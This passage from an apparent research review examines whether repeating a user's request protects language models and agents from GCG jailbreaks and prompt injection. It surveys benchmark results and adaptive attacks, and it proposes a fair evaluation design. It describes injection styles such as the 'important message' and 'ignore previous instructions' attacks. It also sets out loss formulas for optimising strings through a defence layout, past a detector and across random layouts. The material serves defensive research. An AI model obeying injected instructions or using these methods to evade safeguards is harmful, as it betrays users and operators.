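Yin and colleagues then ran three adaptive attacks on the complete system with Qwen. A fuzzing method that mutates prompts succeeded 4% of the time, PAIR 10%, and a genetic version of AutoDAN 22%. All three produce readable prompts and use only the system's responses. DoubtProbe has not been tested against a GCG search whose loss includes the rebuilding step and the harmful-intent check.

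## Does repeating the user's task protect agents from injected instructions?

Researchers have tested the sandwich layout mostly in agents, against prompt injection. It usually lowers the attack success rate, but on some benchmarks it makes almost no difference. Prompt injection is a related threat, but not the same one, so these results aren't direct evidence about GCG jailbreaks.

### How the layout works in an agent

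An agent is a model that can call tools, for example to read email or send a bank transfer. The model outputs a tool call, the software runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then generates its next step.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the file to send money elsewhere. In the version that *RAISED* tests, after the file's contents enter the prompt, the software adds a message in the user's role that reads "Please always remember that your task is", followed by the original request. It does this after every tool result, so the user's request is always the last thing in the prompt before the model acts. If T is the task and O₁ and O₂ are two tool results, the model's third decision follows the sequence T O₁ T O₂ T, not counting the model's own tool calls.

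Injected instructions are an easier problem than jailbreaks, because the software already has a clean copy of an honest user's task. The defence works as long as the agent sticks to that task, even if the model does not recognise the injection as harmful.

### The first large test

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 97 user tasks in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank. It pairs these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. After each run, code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

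The main attack is a fixed text called "important message". In it, the attacker poses as the user, addresses the model by name and asks it to do another task before the original one.

With the task repeated after each tool call, this attack succeeded against GPT-4o 27.8% of the time. The paper gives two success rates for the undefended model, 57.7% in one table and 47.7% in two others, so repetition stopped either about half or about two-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The agent also completed more of the users' tasks while under attack, 67.3% with repetition compared with 50.0% without it.

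Two other defences blocked more attacks. One, which has the model choose its tools before it reads any untrusted text, cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It cannot help when the user's task and the attacker's need the same tools, as in 17% of the test cases. The other, a classifier that stops the agent when it detects an injection, cut the rate to about 8%, but the agent completed only 21.1% of users' tasks under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues call repetition a reasonable defence against their own attack but doubt that it would withstand an adaptive one.

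They also found that injections near the end of a tool result worked best, succeeding up to 70% of the time on GPT-4o. This suggests that the sandwich helps partly because it puts the user's task close to the model's next decision, where text may have the most influence.

### The same defence on four benchmarks

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) uses repetition as a baseline for its own defence, in which a second model cleans each tool result. The main AgentDojo table reprints the 27.8% figure, but the appendix reports new runs with a more detailed attack that also names the tool to call and the inputs to give it.

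Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran three other benchmarks. InjecAgent gives the model a single simulated tool result containing an injection. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has the agent plan at least two steps and choose tools for each. τ-bench consists of long conversations, to which they added attempts to steal data. Each cell shows the attack success rate without repetition, then with it.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
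|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 34.2% → 23.7% | 36.3% → 23.9% | 38.4% → 32.3% | 21.0% → 12.4% |
| InjecAgent, basic | 8.3% → 1.0% | 69.3% → 46.3% | 6.8% → 2.3% | 1.1% → 0.5% |
| InjecAgent, enhanced | 3.8% → 2.0% | 93.0% → 83.6% | 3.2% → 1.6% | 5.8% → 2.2% |
| ASB, original | 67.5% → 66.9% | 62.6% → 62.4% | – | 13.9% → 11.5% |
| ASB, corrected | 9.3% → 8.9% | 52.9% → 54.1% | – | 10.8% → 8.8% |
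| τ-bench | 56.1% → 52.7% | – | 40.9% → 42.6% | – |

On AgentDojo, repeating the user's task reduced successful attacks by 16% to 41% across all four models. It also helped in every InjecAgent test. On τ-bench and ASB the changes were small, and in two cases attacks succeeded slightly more often with the defence in place.

The ASB figures for GPT-4o come from the appendix because the paper's main table lists the shares of user tasks completed, 68.75% without repetition and 69.12% with it, as attack success rates. These were apparently copied into the wrong column. The correct figures lead to the same conclusion. The InjecAgent figure of 2.0% for GPT-4o under the enhanced attack also looks wrong, because it is supposed to combine two kinds of attack that the paper lists at under 1% each.

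### Comparison with trained defences

*RAISED* compares the sandwich with two defences that retrain the model. SecAlign++ trains the model on pairs of replies to prefer the one that answers the user over the one that obeys an injection. The paper's own method, also called RAISED, has a model invent tool-use tasks, solve them, and write injections for the tool results. A copy of the model then learns to give the same next-token probabilities with an injection present as the original gives without one.

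The table shows attack success rates for fixed attacks on three open-weight models. AgentDyn, the second benchmark, has longer tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life.

| Model and benchmark | No defence | Sandwich | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDojo | 39.5% | 34.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDyn | 53.4% | 56.1% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, AgentDojo | 11.7% | 6.3% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
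| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, AgentDyn | 17.6% | 11.9% | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDojo | 5.8% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDyn | 4.2% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Training protected Gemma far better than the sandwich did. The sandwich stopped few attacks on AgentDojo, and on AgentDyn attacks succeeded more often with it, though that increase could be chance because the sandwich had only one run. The choice of defence matters less on Qwen, which already resists most of these attacks. On AgentDojo, marking where each tool result starts and ends and telling Qwen not to obey anything in between worked as well as RAISED.

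The improvement on Nemotron may partly reflect a reduced ability to use tools. With no attack present, the sandwich cut the share of workplace tasks that Nemotron completed on another benchmark from 21.3% to 12.9%. An attack succeeds only if the agent makes the right tool calls, so an agent that uses tools less well is harder to exploit.

### Why the benefit varies

Much of the ASB result comes from how the benchmark counts successful attacks. After the agent has chosen its tools, the original benchmark adds the attacker's tool to every step and counts any use of it as a successful attack. No reminder can stop the tool from being added. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues removed this forced step, the success rate on undefended GPT-4o fell from 67.5% to 9.3%.

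Repetition still made little difference after this correction. One likely reason is that an agent can pick the attacker's tool without being misled by an injection. Bhagwatkar and colleagues note that several of these tools look harmless, and that Llama tends to call every tool available. ASB may therefore measure how agents choose tools more than whether they obey injected text.

The wording of the injection also matters. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tested three kinds of injection on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. A direct order succeeded 2.2% of the time and an order to ignore earlier instructions 3.1%, so a defence had little room to reduce either rate. The "important message" attack succeeded 26.5% of the time, and repetition cut this to 14.8%.

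In the InjecAgent tests, the enhanced attack includes an instruction to ignore all previous instructions, and it succeeded against undefended Llama 93.0% of the time. Repeating the user's task prevented only about a tenth of those successes, compared with a third for the basic attack. Repetition helped little against the enhanced attack even though the repeated task comes after the injection and so is not literally one of the "previous" instructions.

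An injection can be compatible with the user's task. The "Important message" injection is an instruction to do the attacker's task first and then return to the user's, so an agent can follow both the injection and the reminder. This may be why many of these attacks succeed despite the reminder. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) studied covert injections on four models and found that prompt-based defences, including repetition, gave inconsistent protection and in some settings none.

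But conflict with the task cannot be the whole explanation. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests attacks that tamper with the user's own task. The agent still uses the tools the task needs, but the attacker's text leads it to use them harmfully. Across the models tested, the sandwich defence lowered the attacks' average success rate from 17.0% to 10.4%. Among the defences that kept at least 90% of ordinary performance, only DRIFT, an isolation method, did better, at 6.6%. Repeating the task does not show the agent which details in a tool result are false, so it is unclear why it helped this much.

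The attacker's share of the text may matter as well. Undefended GPT-4o was most vulnerable in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this is because attackers control much of the tool output there. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' runs, repetition cut the attack success rate by a quarter on the Slack tasks (from 60.6% to 45.4%) and by more than half on the office tasks (from 11.6% to 4.9%). The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the cause.

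Tool results in AgentDyn can also contain legitimate instructions that the agent must follow to finish the task, and restating the original request does not identify which instructions are legitimate. This might explain why the sandwich defence failed on Gemma, although it reduced successful attacks on the other two models.

### What carries over to GCG jailbreaks

The agent results show that text placed after the attacker's text can change what a model does, even though the attacker's text is still there. A sandwich defence against a GCG suffix relies on the same effect. But the experiments do not separate the effect of the reminder's position from that of its content. A test of this would compare the reminder with neutral text of the same length, also placed after the tool result.

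The main difference between repeating a user's task to protect an agent and repeating a prompt to stop a jailbreak is the content being repeated. The user's task gives the agent something legitimate to do, whereas a second copy of a harmful request helps only if it triggers a refusal.

Most of these injections are in plain language and mean the same thing wherever they appear, but a finished GCG string may depend much more on its position. The sandwich could therefore stop a larger share of fixed GCG strings than of fixed injections. Chen and colleagues tested GCG injections against a sandwich, but their test does not settle this because the attack was adaptive.

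## Does the defence survive an attacker who knows the layout?

The defence probably does not survive if the attacker can rerun the search with the layout included. An attacker who knows a fixed layout can apply it to every candidate string before measuring the loss. Published attacks of this kind on a sandwich layout are prompt injections, not jailbreaks, but they succeeded often enough to make the defence look weak.

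### The layout becomes part of the loss

Write T(R, A) for the prompt that the model receives once the software has arranged the request R and the adversarial string A. With no defence, T gives R A. With the sandwich, it gives R (R A) R. An attacker who knows T replaces the usual GCG loss with

L_T(A) = −log p(t | T(R, A))

where t is the target phrase. The rest of the search stays the same. The text that the defence adds is fixed, like the chat tokens, so it is just one more part of the surroundings to which GCG fits the string.

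The layout can change how many attack strings work and how easily a search finds one, but it does not reduce the number of strings an attacker can try.

Verbatim repetition puts two copies of A in the prompt, and every swap changes both. The gradient for a token of A is then the sum of the gradients at its two positions. As an invented example, suppose the gradients predict that putting [D] in the first slot would raise the loss by 0.10 through the first copy of A and lower it by 0.30 through the second. GCG then ranks [D] by the combined estimate, a drop of 0.20. The search therefore still works when the string is copied. Whether repetition makes successful strings rarer is harder to predict, because the two copies could interfere with each other or could give the attack two ways to influence the chat tokens.

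Longer prompts also take longer to run. In the 30-token example, the layouts at most double the user's text, so testing each candidate takes up to roughly twice as long. That would not deter an attacker already prepared to test 256,000 candidates. A layout gives real protection only if working strings are much rarer under T, or much harder to reach, and only experiments can show whether they are.

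### GCG attacks optimised through a sandwich

The closest experiment is in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025). They took 100 test cases from InjecAgent, added an adversarial string to each injected instruction, and optimised the string with the defence in place. One of their eight defences, the sandwich, restated the user's instruction after the tool result and told the agent to follow only that instruction. They tested it on a Vicuna-7B agent.

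Without a defence or an adversarial string, the injections succeeded 56% of the time on this agent. The sandwich was one of the three strongest defences against these plain injections, partly because it made the agent produce more unusable output. When Zhan and colleagues counted only valid output, it was still the best of the defences that only change the prompt. Once they optimised strings with the sandwich in place, the attack succeeded more than half the time, as adaptive attacks did against all eight defences. The strings were as long as those in the original GCG attack and the searches ran for as many steps, so breaking the sandwich did not require an unusually long string or search.

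Zhan and colleagues also tested each set of strings against the defences it was not made for. Strings optimised with the sandwich defence in place worked much better against it than strings optimised for other defences or for no defence. This supports the idea that a new layout disrupts a finished string, but it also shows that an attacker can undo much of the disruption by optimising again with the new layout.

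A sandwich against jailbreaks has an extra component that an attacker can target, because the software must first extract the request. Zhan and colleagues faced a similar problem with defences that use a second model to detect injections. They added a term to the loss:

L_joint = α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect

The first term rewards a string for controlling the agent, the second rewards it for getting past the detector, and α sets the balance between them. On the Vicuna agent, the share of attacks detected fell from 61% to 1% for a trained classifier and from 34% to zero for a model asked to answer yes or no. A model that extracts requests might be just as easy to fool.

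Long prompts may slow the search. In a small test on AgentDojo, adaptive GCG succeeded in 9 of 16 cases against an undefended Llama-3-8B agent, and in 7 of 16 against one warned to ignore instructions in tool results. Prompts averaged 3,823 tokens on AgentDojo and 1,033 on InjecAgent. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the longer context makes optimisation harder, though the tasks also differ. A sandwich adds only a few dozen tokens to a typical jailbreak, so it would gain little from this effect.

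The jailbreak evidence is more mixed. In *Beyond Suffixes*, strings optimised to come before the request worked almost as often as ordinary suffixes, so moving the request is a weak defence against an attacker who optimises for the new layout. But adaptive GCG succeeded only 15% of the time on Llama 2 when Xiong and colleagues placed one of their optimised patches after the user's text. Well-chosen text after the adversarial string can therefore make the search harder, at least on a model with strong safety training and with an ordinary search budget.

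### Attackers who write in plain language

An attacker who knows the layout can also use a method other than GCG. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The automated attacks repeatedly propose prompts, score them against the defended system, and use the scores to produce better ones. One version uses gradients, one trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and one runs a genetic algorithm in which a language model rewrites the candidate prompts. More than 500 people also tried to break some of the defences in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

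Two of the defences were the sandwich and spotlighting, which uses markers to help the model tell trusted from untrusted text. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. The genetic search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The human competitors found 178 successful attacks on the sandwich and 265 on spotlighting.

In the paper's example of an injection that beat the sandwich defence, the attacker's task appears as a step the agent must complete before doing what the user asked. This injection, like the "important message" one, does not conflict with a reminder of the user's request. The paper reports no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and those that worked without them.

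The jump from 1% to 95% is large, but the starting figure depends heavily on the test. Debenedetti and colleagues measured 27.8% with the same layout on the same benchmark, using GPT-4o. The 95% figure comes from a test that deliberately gave the attacker a large computing budget, on the reasoning that a defence is not secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. It shows that a determined attacker can break a sandwich, but not how much more work this takes than attacking the undefended model. That difference matters to a defender who expects less determined attackers.

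The paper's test of RPO, the optimised defensive prompt, is closer to GCG because it used jailbreaks. Gradient-based and reinforcement-learning attacks both succeeded against it almost every time. The published example from the reinforcement-learning attack is a readable request presented as research for a thriller, and it contains no gibberish for a changed layout to displace. A layout might therefore stop every GCG string and still leave the model easy to jailbreak.

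### An adaptive attacker on a small budget

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker with much less information, who has no access to the weights, does not know which defence is running, and sees only how often each injection succeeds. The attack starts from known injections and runs for six rounds. In each round, a language model receives a ranked list of earlier attempts, generates possible reasons why some did better, and writes a new one.

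Ma and colleagues tested spotlighting and a reminder, but not a sandwich. The reminder is a sentence placed before each tool result, telling the agent not to carry out any instructions in that result. The table gives attack success rates on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, first for the benchmark's fixed attack and then for the adaptive one.

| Model | No defence | Reminder | Spotlighting |
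|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% / 52.4% | 39.3% / 40.4% | 51.7% / 46.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% / 8.7% | 0.8% / 2.1% | 3.1% / 5.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50.4% / 34.7% | 45.0% / 29.6% | 54.5% / 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% / 16.5% | 4.9% / 5.9% | 13.9% / 13.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% / 1.8% | 0.0% / 1.0% | 0.0% / 1.8% |

The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required it to produce a new injection. A real attacker could reuse the old text wherever it worked better, so the higher success rate in each cell is the fairer estimate. On that basis, the reminder still cut the attack's success rate on AgentDojo from 58.6% to 40.4% for GPT-4o-mini and from 22.6% to 5.9% for DeepSeek.

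The benefit was smaller on AgentDyn, where the tasks are more open-ended. By the higher figure again, the reminder cut attack success only from 59.1% to 51.1% on GPT-4o-mini, and success rose slightly on Gemini, from 52.0% to 53.6%. So a simple change to the prompt can make an adaptive attacker with few resources less successful on some models and tasks. That is a better result than one would expect from the 95% in *The Attacker Moves Second*, though that paper did not test the reminder and gave its attackers far greater resources.

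AutoDojo also shows that a defence can stop every fixed attack and still be vulnerable to an adaptive one. In the AgentDojo tests on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences from tool results, stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attack succeeded 28.0% of the time.

The attack's success also depends on the user's request. With the reminder in place on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 23.6% of the time when the request specified everything the agent had to do. The rate was 62.5% when the user let outside content determine the actions, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. There were only 24 cases of this kind, but the gap suggests a likely weakness of the sandwich too. If an attacker adds an item to the list, repeating "do everything on my list" gives the agent no reason to skip it.

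### Keeping the layout secret

Security researchers usually assume that attackers will find out which layout the software uses, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. Attackers may not need to know the layout, though, because it affects every reply from the defended system, and a search guided by those replies adapts to it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* tests this on MELON, a defence that runs an agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection. MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing about the second run. The genetic search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details of it, so secrecy lowered the success rate but did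 not prevent most attacks.

Extra information doesn't always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues gave their attack PIGuard's scores and the reason each attempt had failed, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They think the language model wrote injections aimed at getting past the filter, which made them less effective at directing the agent.

Keeping the layout secret should help most against an attacker who cannot query the defended system freely, such as one who optimises a GCG string on a private copy of the model and gets one chance to use it. Even this attacker can guess the layout, because there are only a few obvious ways to repeat a request. One search can cover several of them by summing their losses, just as Zou and colleagues summed losses over 25 requests to make universal suffixes.

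### Choosing a layout at random

The software could instead choose a layout at random for each prompt. An attacker who knows the K possible layouts, T₁ to T_K, can then minimise the average loss:

L_avg(A) = −[log p(t | T₁(R, A)) + … + log p(t | T_K(R, A))] / K

With eight layouts, testing a candidate string on all of them takes eight runs of the model instead of one, so a search of 256,000 candidates would need about two million runs. The extra computation is significant, but it grows only in proportion to the number of layouts, and the attacker can reduce it by testing each candidate on a few layouts chosen at random. Random layouts would protect the model better if strings that work in all eight were far rarer than strings that work in one. The success of universal suffixes is a reason to doubt that they are so rare, although those suffixes had to work across different requests, not different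 layouts.

The attacker does not need a string that works every time, either. Suppose the best string succeeds on only 5% of attempts because most random layouts defeat it. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

RePD, the extraction defence that randomises its instructions, is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. Random wording cut the success rate of informed attacks on Vicuna-7B from 76% to 6%, but at 6% per attempt, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed 71% of the time.

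These figures assume that attempts are independent. If a string works on 5% of requests under every layout and never works on the others, trying again gains nothing. The defender could also suspend accounts after repeated refusals, or give each account one permanent layout so that resending a prompt does not draw a new one. Neither measure helps when the attacker runs the model privately. In prompt injection, each new user whose agent reads the planted text gives the attacker another attempt.

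### A defence built to obstruct the search

Layout defences were not designed to make optimisation harder, but some defences are. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, fine-tune the model to mislead attackers who search for a suffix. They choose 100 "trap" suffixes that are rare in ordinary text and train the model with four extra loss terms:

1. A string that contains a trap gets a lower attack loss than a similar string without one, so the search is drawn towards it.
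2. A second term keeps the loss of trap strings from falling so low that the model gives the harmful answer.
3. The gradients also favour swaps that put traps into the string.
4. When a trap is present, the model prefers a harmless reply that is not a refusal. An attacker who checks only for refusal phrases then stops too early.

The aim is for an attacker's search to produce either a string that does not work or one containing a trap that the model's operator can recognise.

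On 100 harmful requests, the reported success rate of GCG fell from 28% to 0% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 7% to 0% on Llama-3-8B and from 71% to 5% on Vicuna-13B. These figures are flattering because Du and colleagues count a jailbreak as stopped if its string contains a trap, even when the model gives the harmful answer. Across five attacks and three models, apparently 1,500 attempts in all, there were 124 real jailbreaks, of which 109 were traceable. The true success rate was therefore about 8%, and about 1% of attempts succeeded without leaving a trace. (The abstract puts the average below 0.01%, apparently because it treats a proportion of 0.01 as a percentage.)

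TrapSuffix still did well against GCG under the stricter count. The three models gave 9 harmful answers in 300 attempts, down from 106 before the training. Another attack, designed to produce suffixes that transfer between models, obtained 91 harmful answers, all of them traceable. The value of tracing depends on how the operator uses it. Blocking every prompt that contains a trap would be risky, because Du and colleagues calibrated the test so that up to a fifth of ordinary prompts might contain one too.

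GCG attackers then received between 20% and 100% of the list of traps to avoid. None of these attacks succeeded on 25 requests to Qwen2.5-7B. With the full list, the finished strings contained no traps, so tracing would have been useless, but the strings still failed. Raising the limit to 4,000 iterations did not help the attackers.

This is better evidence than most defences have, but it is weaker than it looks because the test used only 25 requests. GCG succeeded on four of them against the undefended model and on none against the defended one. If the defence had no effect, there would still be about a 1 in 18 chance that all four successes were against the undefended model. GCG's true success rate against the defended model could be as high as 14%.

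The informed attackers also made little use of what they knew. They avoided the traps and searched for longer, but kept the usual GCG loss. TrapSuffix weakens the link between that loss and a harmful answer. Du and colleagues report that the loss fell further, relative to its starting value, on the defended models than on the undefended ones. An attacker who understood that the link was weaker would choose a different target phrase or judge candidates by the model's full replies. Du and colleagues tested neither change, so the defence may prevent only one way of finding a working string.

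TrapSuffix tries to make successful attack strings harder to find, and a prompt layout would have to do the same to stop an attacker who knows it. A sandwich layout, by contrast, leaves the model's weights unchanged and isn't designed to obstruct the search, though it might do so as a side effect.

### What a fair test would compare

A fair test of the sandwich would keep the model, requests and judge the same and vary only the layout and how the attacker optimises the string. In the table, F is neutral text with as many tokens as R.

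| Prompt the model receives | Where the attacker optimises A | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| R | No string | Measures how often the model answers without an attack |
| R A | R A | Measures the attack with no defence |
| R (R A) R | R A | Tests the sandwich against a fixed attack |
| F (R A) F | R A | Tests whether any extra text would do as well |
| The extracted request alone | R A | Tests whether the sandwich beats simply removing A |
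| R (R A) R | The sandwich, at the same budget | Tests an informed attacker |
| R (R A) R | The sandwich, at larger budgets | Tests whether more computing defeats the defence |

The filler control matters because a sandwich both moves the adversarial string away from the chat tokens and repeats the request. If neutral text stops as many attacks as copies of the request do, the benefit comes from position, and the defender can skip the difficult step of extracting the request. Evaluators should also test the filler against strings optimised with it in place, since it might stop fixed strings but not these. Verbatim repetition needs its own control, with filler in place of the first copy of the prompt.

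Researchers should use real software to extract the request from R A, the request followed by the adversarial suffix. If they supplied a perfect copy of R instead, both the sandwich and sending R alone would appear to work better than they would in practice.

An equal budget could mean the same number of candidates or the same computing time. These differ because the sandwich makes each candidate slower to test, so a fair comparison would report both. It would also show how the attack's success rate rises with the budget. If an attacker needed ten times the computing time to reach the same success rate, the layout would be useful against casual attackers, even if it did not stop well-funded ones.

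The defence should also be tested against adaptive attacks other than GCG. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted both GCG and TAP to AgentDojo in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Ma and colleagues report that black-box search like TAP did better than GCG in that study. A failed GCG attack might therefore reflect the limits of GCG more than the strength of the layout.

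The test also needs current models on which the attack works reasonably often without a defence. Tan and colleagues' 4.0% attack success rate on GPT-OSS-20B leaves almost no room for a defence to show an improvement. Researchers could use a stronger search on such a model, or choose an open-weight model that is easier to attack. They should also have people check a sample of the replies, because automated judges can be wrong, and an adaptive search that uses a judge's score may find harmless replies that the judge rates as harmful.

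Finally, the test needs enough requests. Suppose an attack succeeds on 5 of 100 requests when the defence adds copies of the request, and on 10 of 100 when it adds neutral filler. The 95% intervals for the true rates are about 2% to 11% and 6% to 17%, so the test could not establish that copies work better than filler. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10%, researchers would need about 430 requests in each condition, or fewer if they compared the results request by request. AdvBench has enough harmful instructions for this.

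## What does repetition cost or gain in ordinary use?

A layout defence rearranges every prompt, and most prompts come from honest users. Verbatim repetition can help those users by making many models more accurate when they answer without reasoning first. There is much less evidence about the sandwich layout, and apparently none about how either layout changes what a model refuses.

### Why a second copy can help

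*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested verbatim repetition as a way to improve accuracy, not as a defence. The paper's explanation is that tokens can't attend to later ones under causal attention, so when a prompt gives context C and then a question Q, the model processes C before it has seen Q. When the prompt is repeated as C Q C Q, every token in the second copy can attend to all of the first, so the model processes C again with Q available.

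Repetition helps most when the model has to find something in the prompt. In one test, the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, so nothing marks that name as important on the first pass. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. All the models also improved strongly at finding the name between two others in a list. Leviathan and colleagues designed both tasks to show the benefit of repetition, so ordinary prompts should gain less.

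The full test covered seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, all told not to reason. It used the two lookup tasks and five public benchmarks of science, general knowledge and mathematics. The three multiple-choice benchmarks each ran twice, once with the question first and once with the answer options first, making ten tests per model and 70 in all. Repetition did significantly better in 47 and significantly worse in none. The threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, chance would produce only about seven significant results, split between wins and losses.

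Repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question. Moving the request to the end without copying it creates the same order, so it could make some ordinary prompts harder to answer.

Leviathan and colleagues also padded prompts with full stops until they were as long as repeated prompts. This did not improve accuracy, so the benefit comes from the repeated words, not the extra length. They measured accuracy, output length and speed, but did not test harmful requests, refusals or attacks.

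### Newer models and reasoning

The benefit mostly disappears when a model reasons before answering. With step-by-step reasoning, Leviathan and colleagues counted 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties in 28 tests. They point out that reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the prompt, so the model already makes its own second copy. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues describe the same repetition in many reasoning models.

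In *Copy-Pasting Your Prompt Twice Makes LLMs Smarter*, an undated post for the software company orq.ai, Akhmedova repeated the experiment on 13 newer models, comparing three forms of repetition with the original prompt. Of 170 comparisons, 100 showed a significant improvement and 15 a significant loss. Thirteen of the losses came from models with reasoning switched on. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 8 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark. The table shows the average change in accuracy from plain repetition, in percentage points.

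| Task | Models without reasoning | Models with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Name at a given position | +46.0 | +10.4 |
| Name between two others | +24.2 | +5.1 |
| School mathematics | +6.1 | +4.2 |
| Competition mathematics | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Science and common knowledge | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Harder science questions | +0.2 | −0.7 |

The post is less reliable than the original paper. It wrongly lists Llama 3 among the models in the original study, and it gives the average gain on the first task as 32 points, although its own table implies 27. Still, its broad pattern agrees with a separate test by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*. On the text model Qwen2.5-32B, repeating the question added 3.1 points when the prompt required a direct answer but only 0.7 when it allowed reasoning.

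Images seem to be an exception. Zhang and colleagues repeated both the image and the question on 12 models, and every model's average score rose, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. On Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the gain was about the same with reasoning (1.4 points) as without it (1.3). They argue that reasoning adds text but cannot change how the model represented the image before it saw the question. Repetition lowered scores by 1.11 points on one task, where the model must locate the object that a phrase describes, possibly because the prompt contained two copies of each object.

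### Where the copy goes

These gains come from repeating the whole prompt, so they may not apply to a sandwich. Leviathan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaier that repeated only the question and found no gain. A sandwich might still help with lookup tasks, because the model reads the request before the context, but none of these studies tested that.

*Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (Lavrenko, 2026) tests a setup closer to a sandwich. The experiment gave seven models 300 medical multiple-choice questions and an instruction to work through eight steps, such as listing the facts and naming the best alternative answer. The instruction could appear in the system message, before the question, after it, or in any combination of these. A program checked whether each response completed all eight steps.

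| Position of the instruction | Copies | All eight steps completed | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | 1 | 88.8% | 60.4% |
| Before the question | 1 | 92.6% | 59.6% |
| After the question | 1 | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| System message and before | 2 | 91.5% | 60.3% |
| System message and after | 2 | 94.5% | 60.6% |
| Before and after | 2 | 93.5% | 59.7% |
| All three | 3 | 93.2% | 60.1% |

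Adding a copy after the question worked best. It raised completion by 5.7 points when the other copy was in the system message, but by only 0.9 points when the other copy came directly before the question (the sandwich arrangement). An instruction placed only at the end did no better than the average for a single copy, so putting the instruction last does not by itself explain the benefit. Adding a third copy gave no further improvement.

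Averaged over the positions, accuracy was 60.21% with either one copy or two, but individual answers still changed. When Lavrenko grouped the results by model and question, two copies did better in 170 of the 2,100 groups and worse in 171.

Repeating the instruction also made models slightly more likely to break one part of it. The instruction told them not to commit to an answer before the step for a provisional answer, but they did so in 1.52% of completed responses with one copy, 2.30% with two and 3.12% with three.

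The improvement in completed steps was also hard for a person to see. In a blind check of 30 cases that the program had scored as improved, the rater saw no difference in 20 and preferred the response with two copies in the other 10. Lavrenko had required 28 confirmations to validate the program's scores, so the check failed.

Small changes in format can matter more when another program reads the output. Lavrenko tested this with software that detects set phrases in a model's reasoning and edits them. For one type of hearing loss, repeating the instruction after the question raised the share of responses that mentioned a steroid from 84.2% to 97.1%. For another type, the same change lowered the share that kept to the right diagnosis from 78.6% to 73.8%. A company that adds a layout defence to an existing product would need to retest any software that depends on the model's answers.

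All of this evidence comes from medical questions with a long, unusual instruction. In agent tests of the sandwich defence, one model completed fewer workplace tasks even with no attack present, which is another reason not to assume that extra copies are harmless.

Repetition may help more in long conversations. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, found that models follow an instruction such as "Respond in bullet points" less often as a conversation grows. Compliance fell much further when the model's earlier replies had broken the instruction. Repeating only the latest request would not restore an older instruction like this, and repeating the whole conversation at every turn would soon become expensive.

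### The cost of a 2,000-token prompt

Suppose an honest user sends a 2,000-token prompt whose core request is 30 tokens long. Repeating the whole prompt verbatim increases it to 4,000 tokens, while a sandwich adds only two copies of the request, for a total of 2,060.

The computation needed for attention grows faster than the prompt's length, because each token attends to itself and every earlier token. A prompt of n tokens therefore has n(n + 1)/2 pairs of tokens to process.

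| Layout | Tokens the main model reads | Attention pairs | Extra model call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 | 2.0 million | No |
| Verbatim repetition | 4,000 | 8.0 million | No |
| Sandwich | 2,060 | 2.1 million | Yes, to extract the request |
| Request moved to the end | 2,000 | 2.0 million | Yes, to extract the request |

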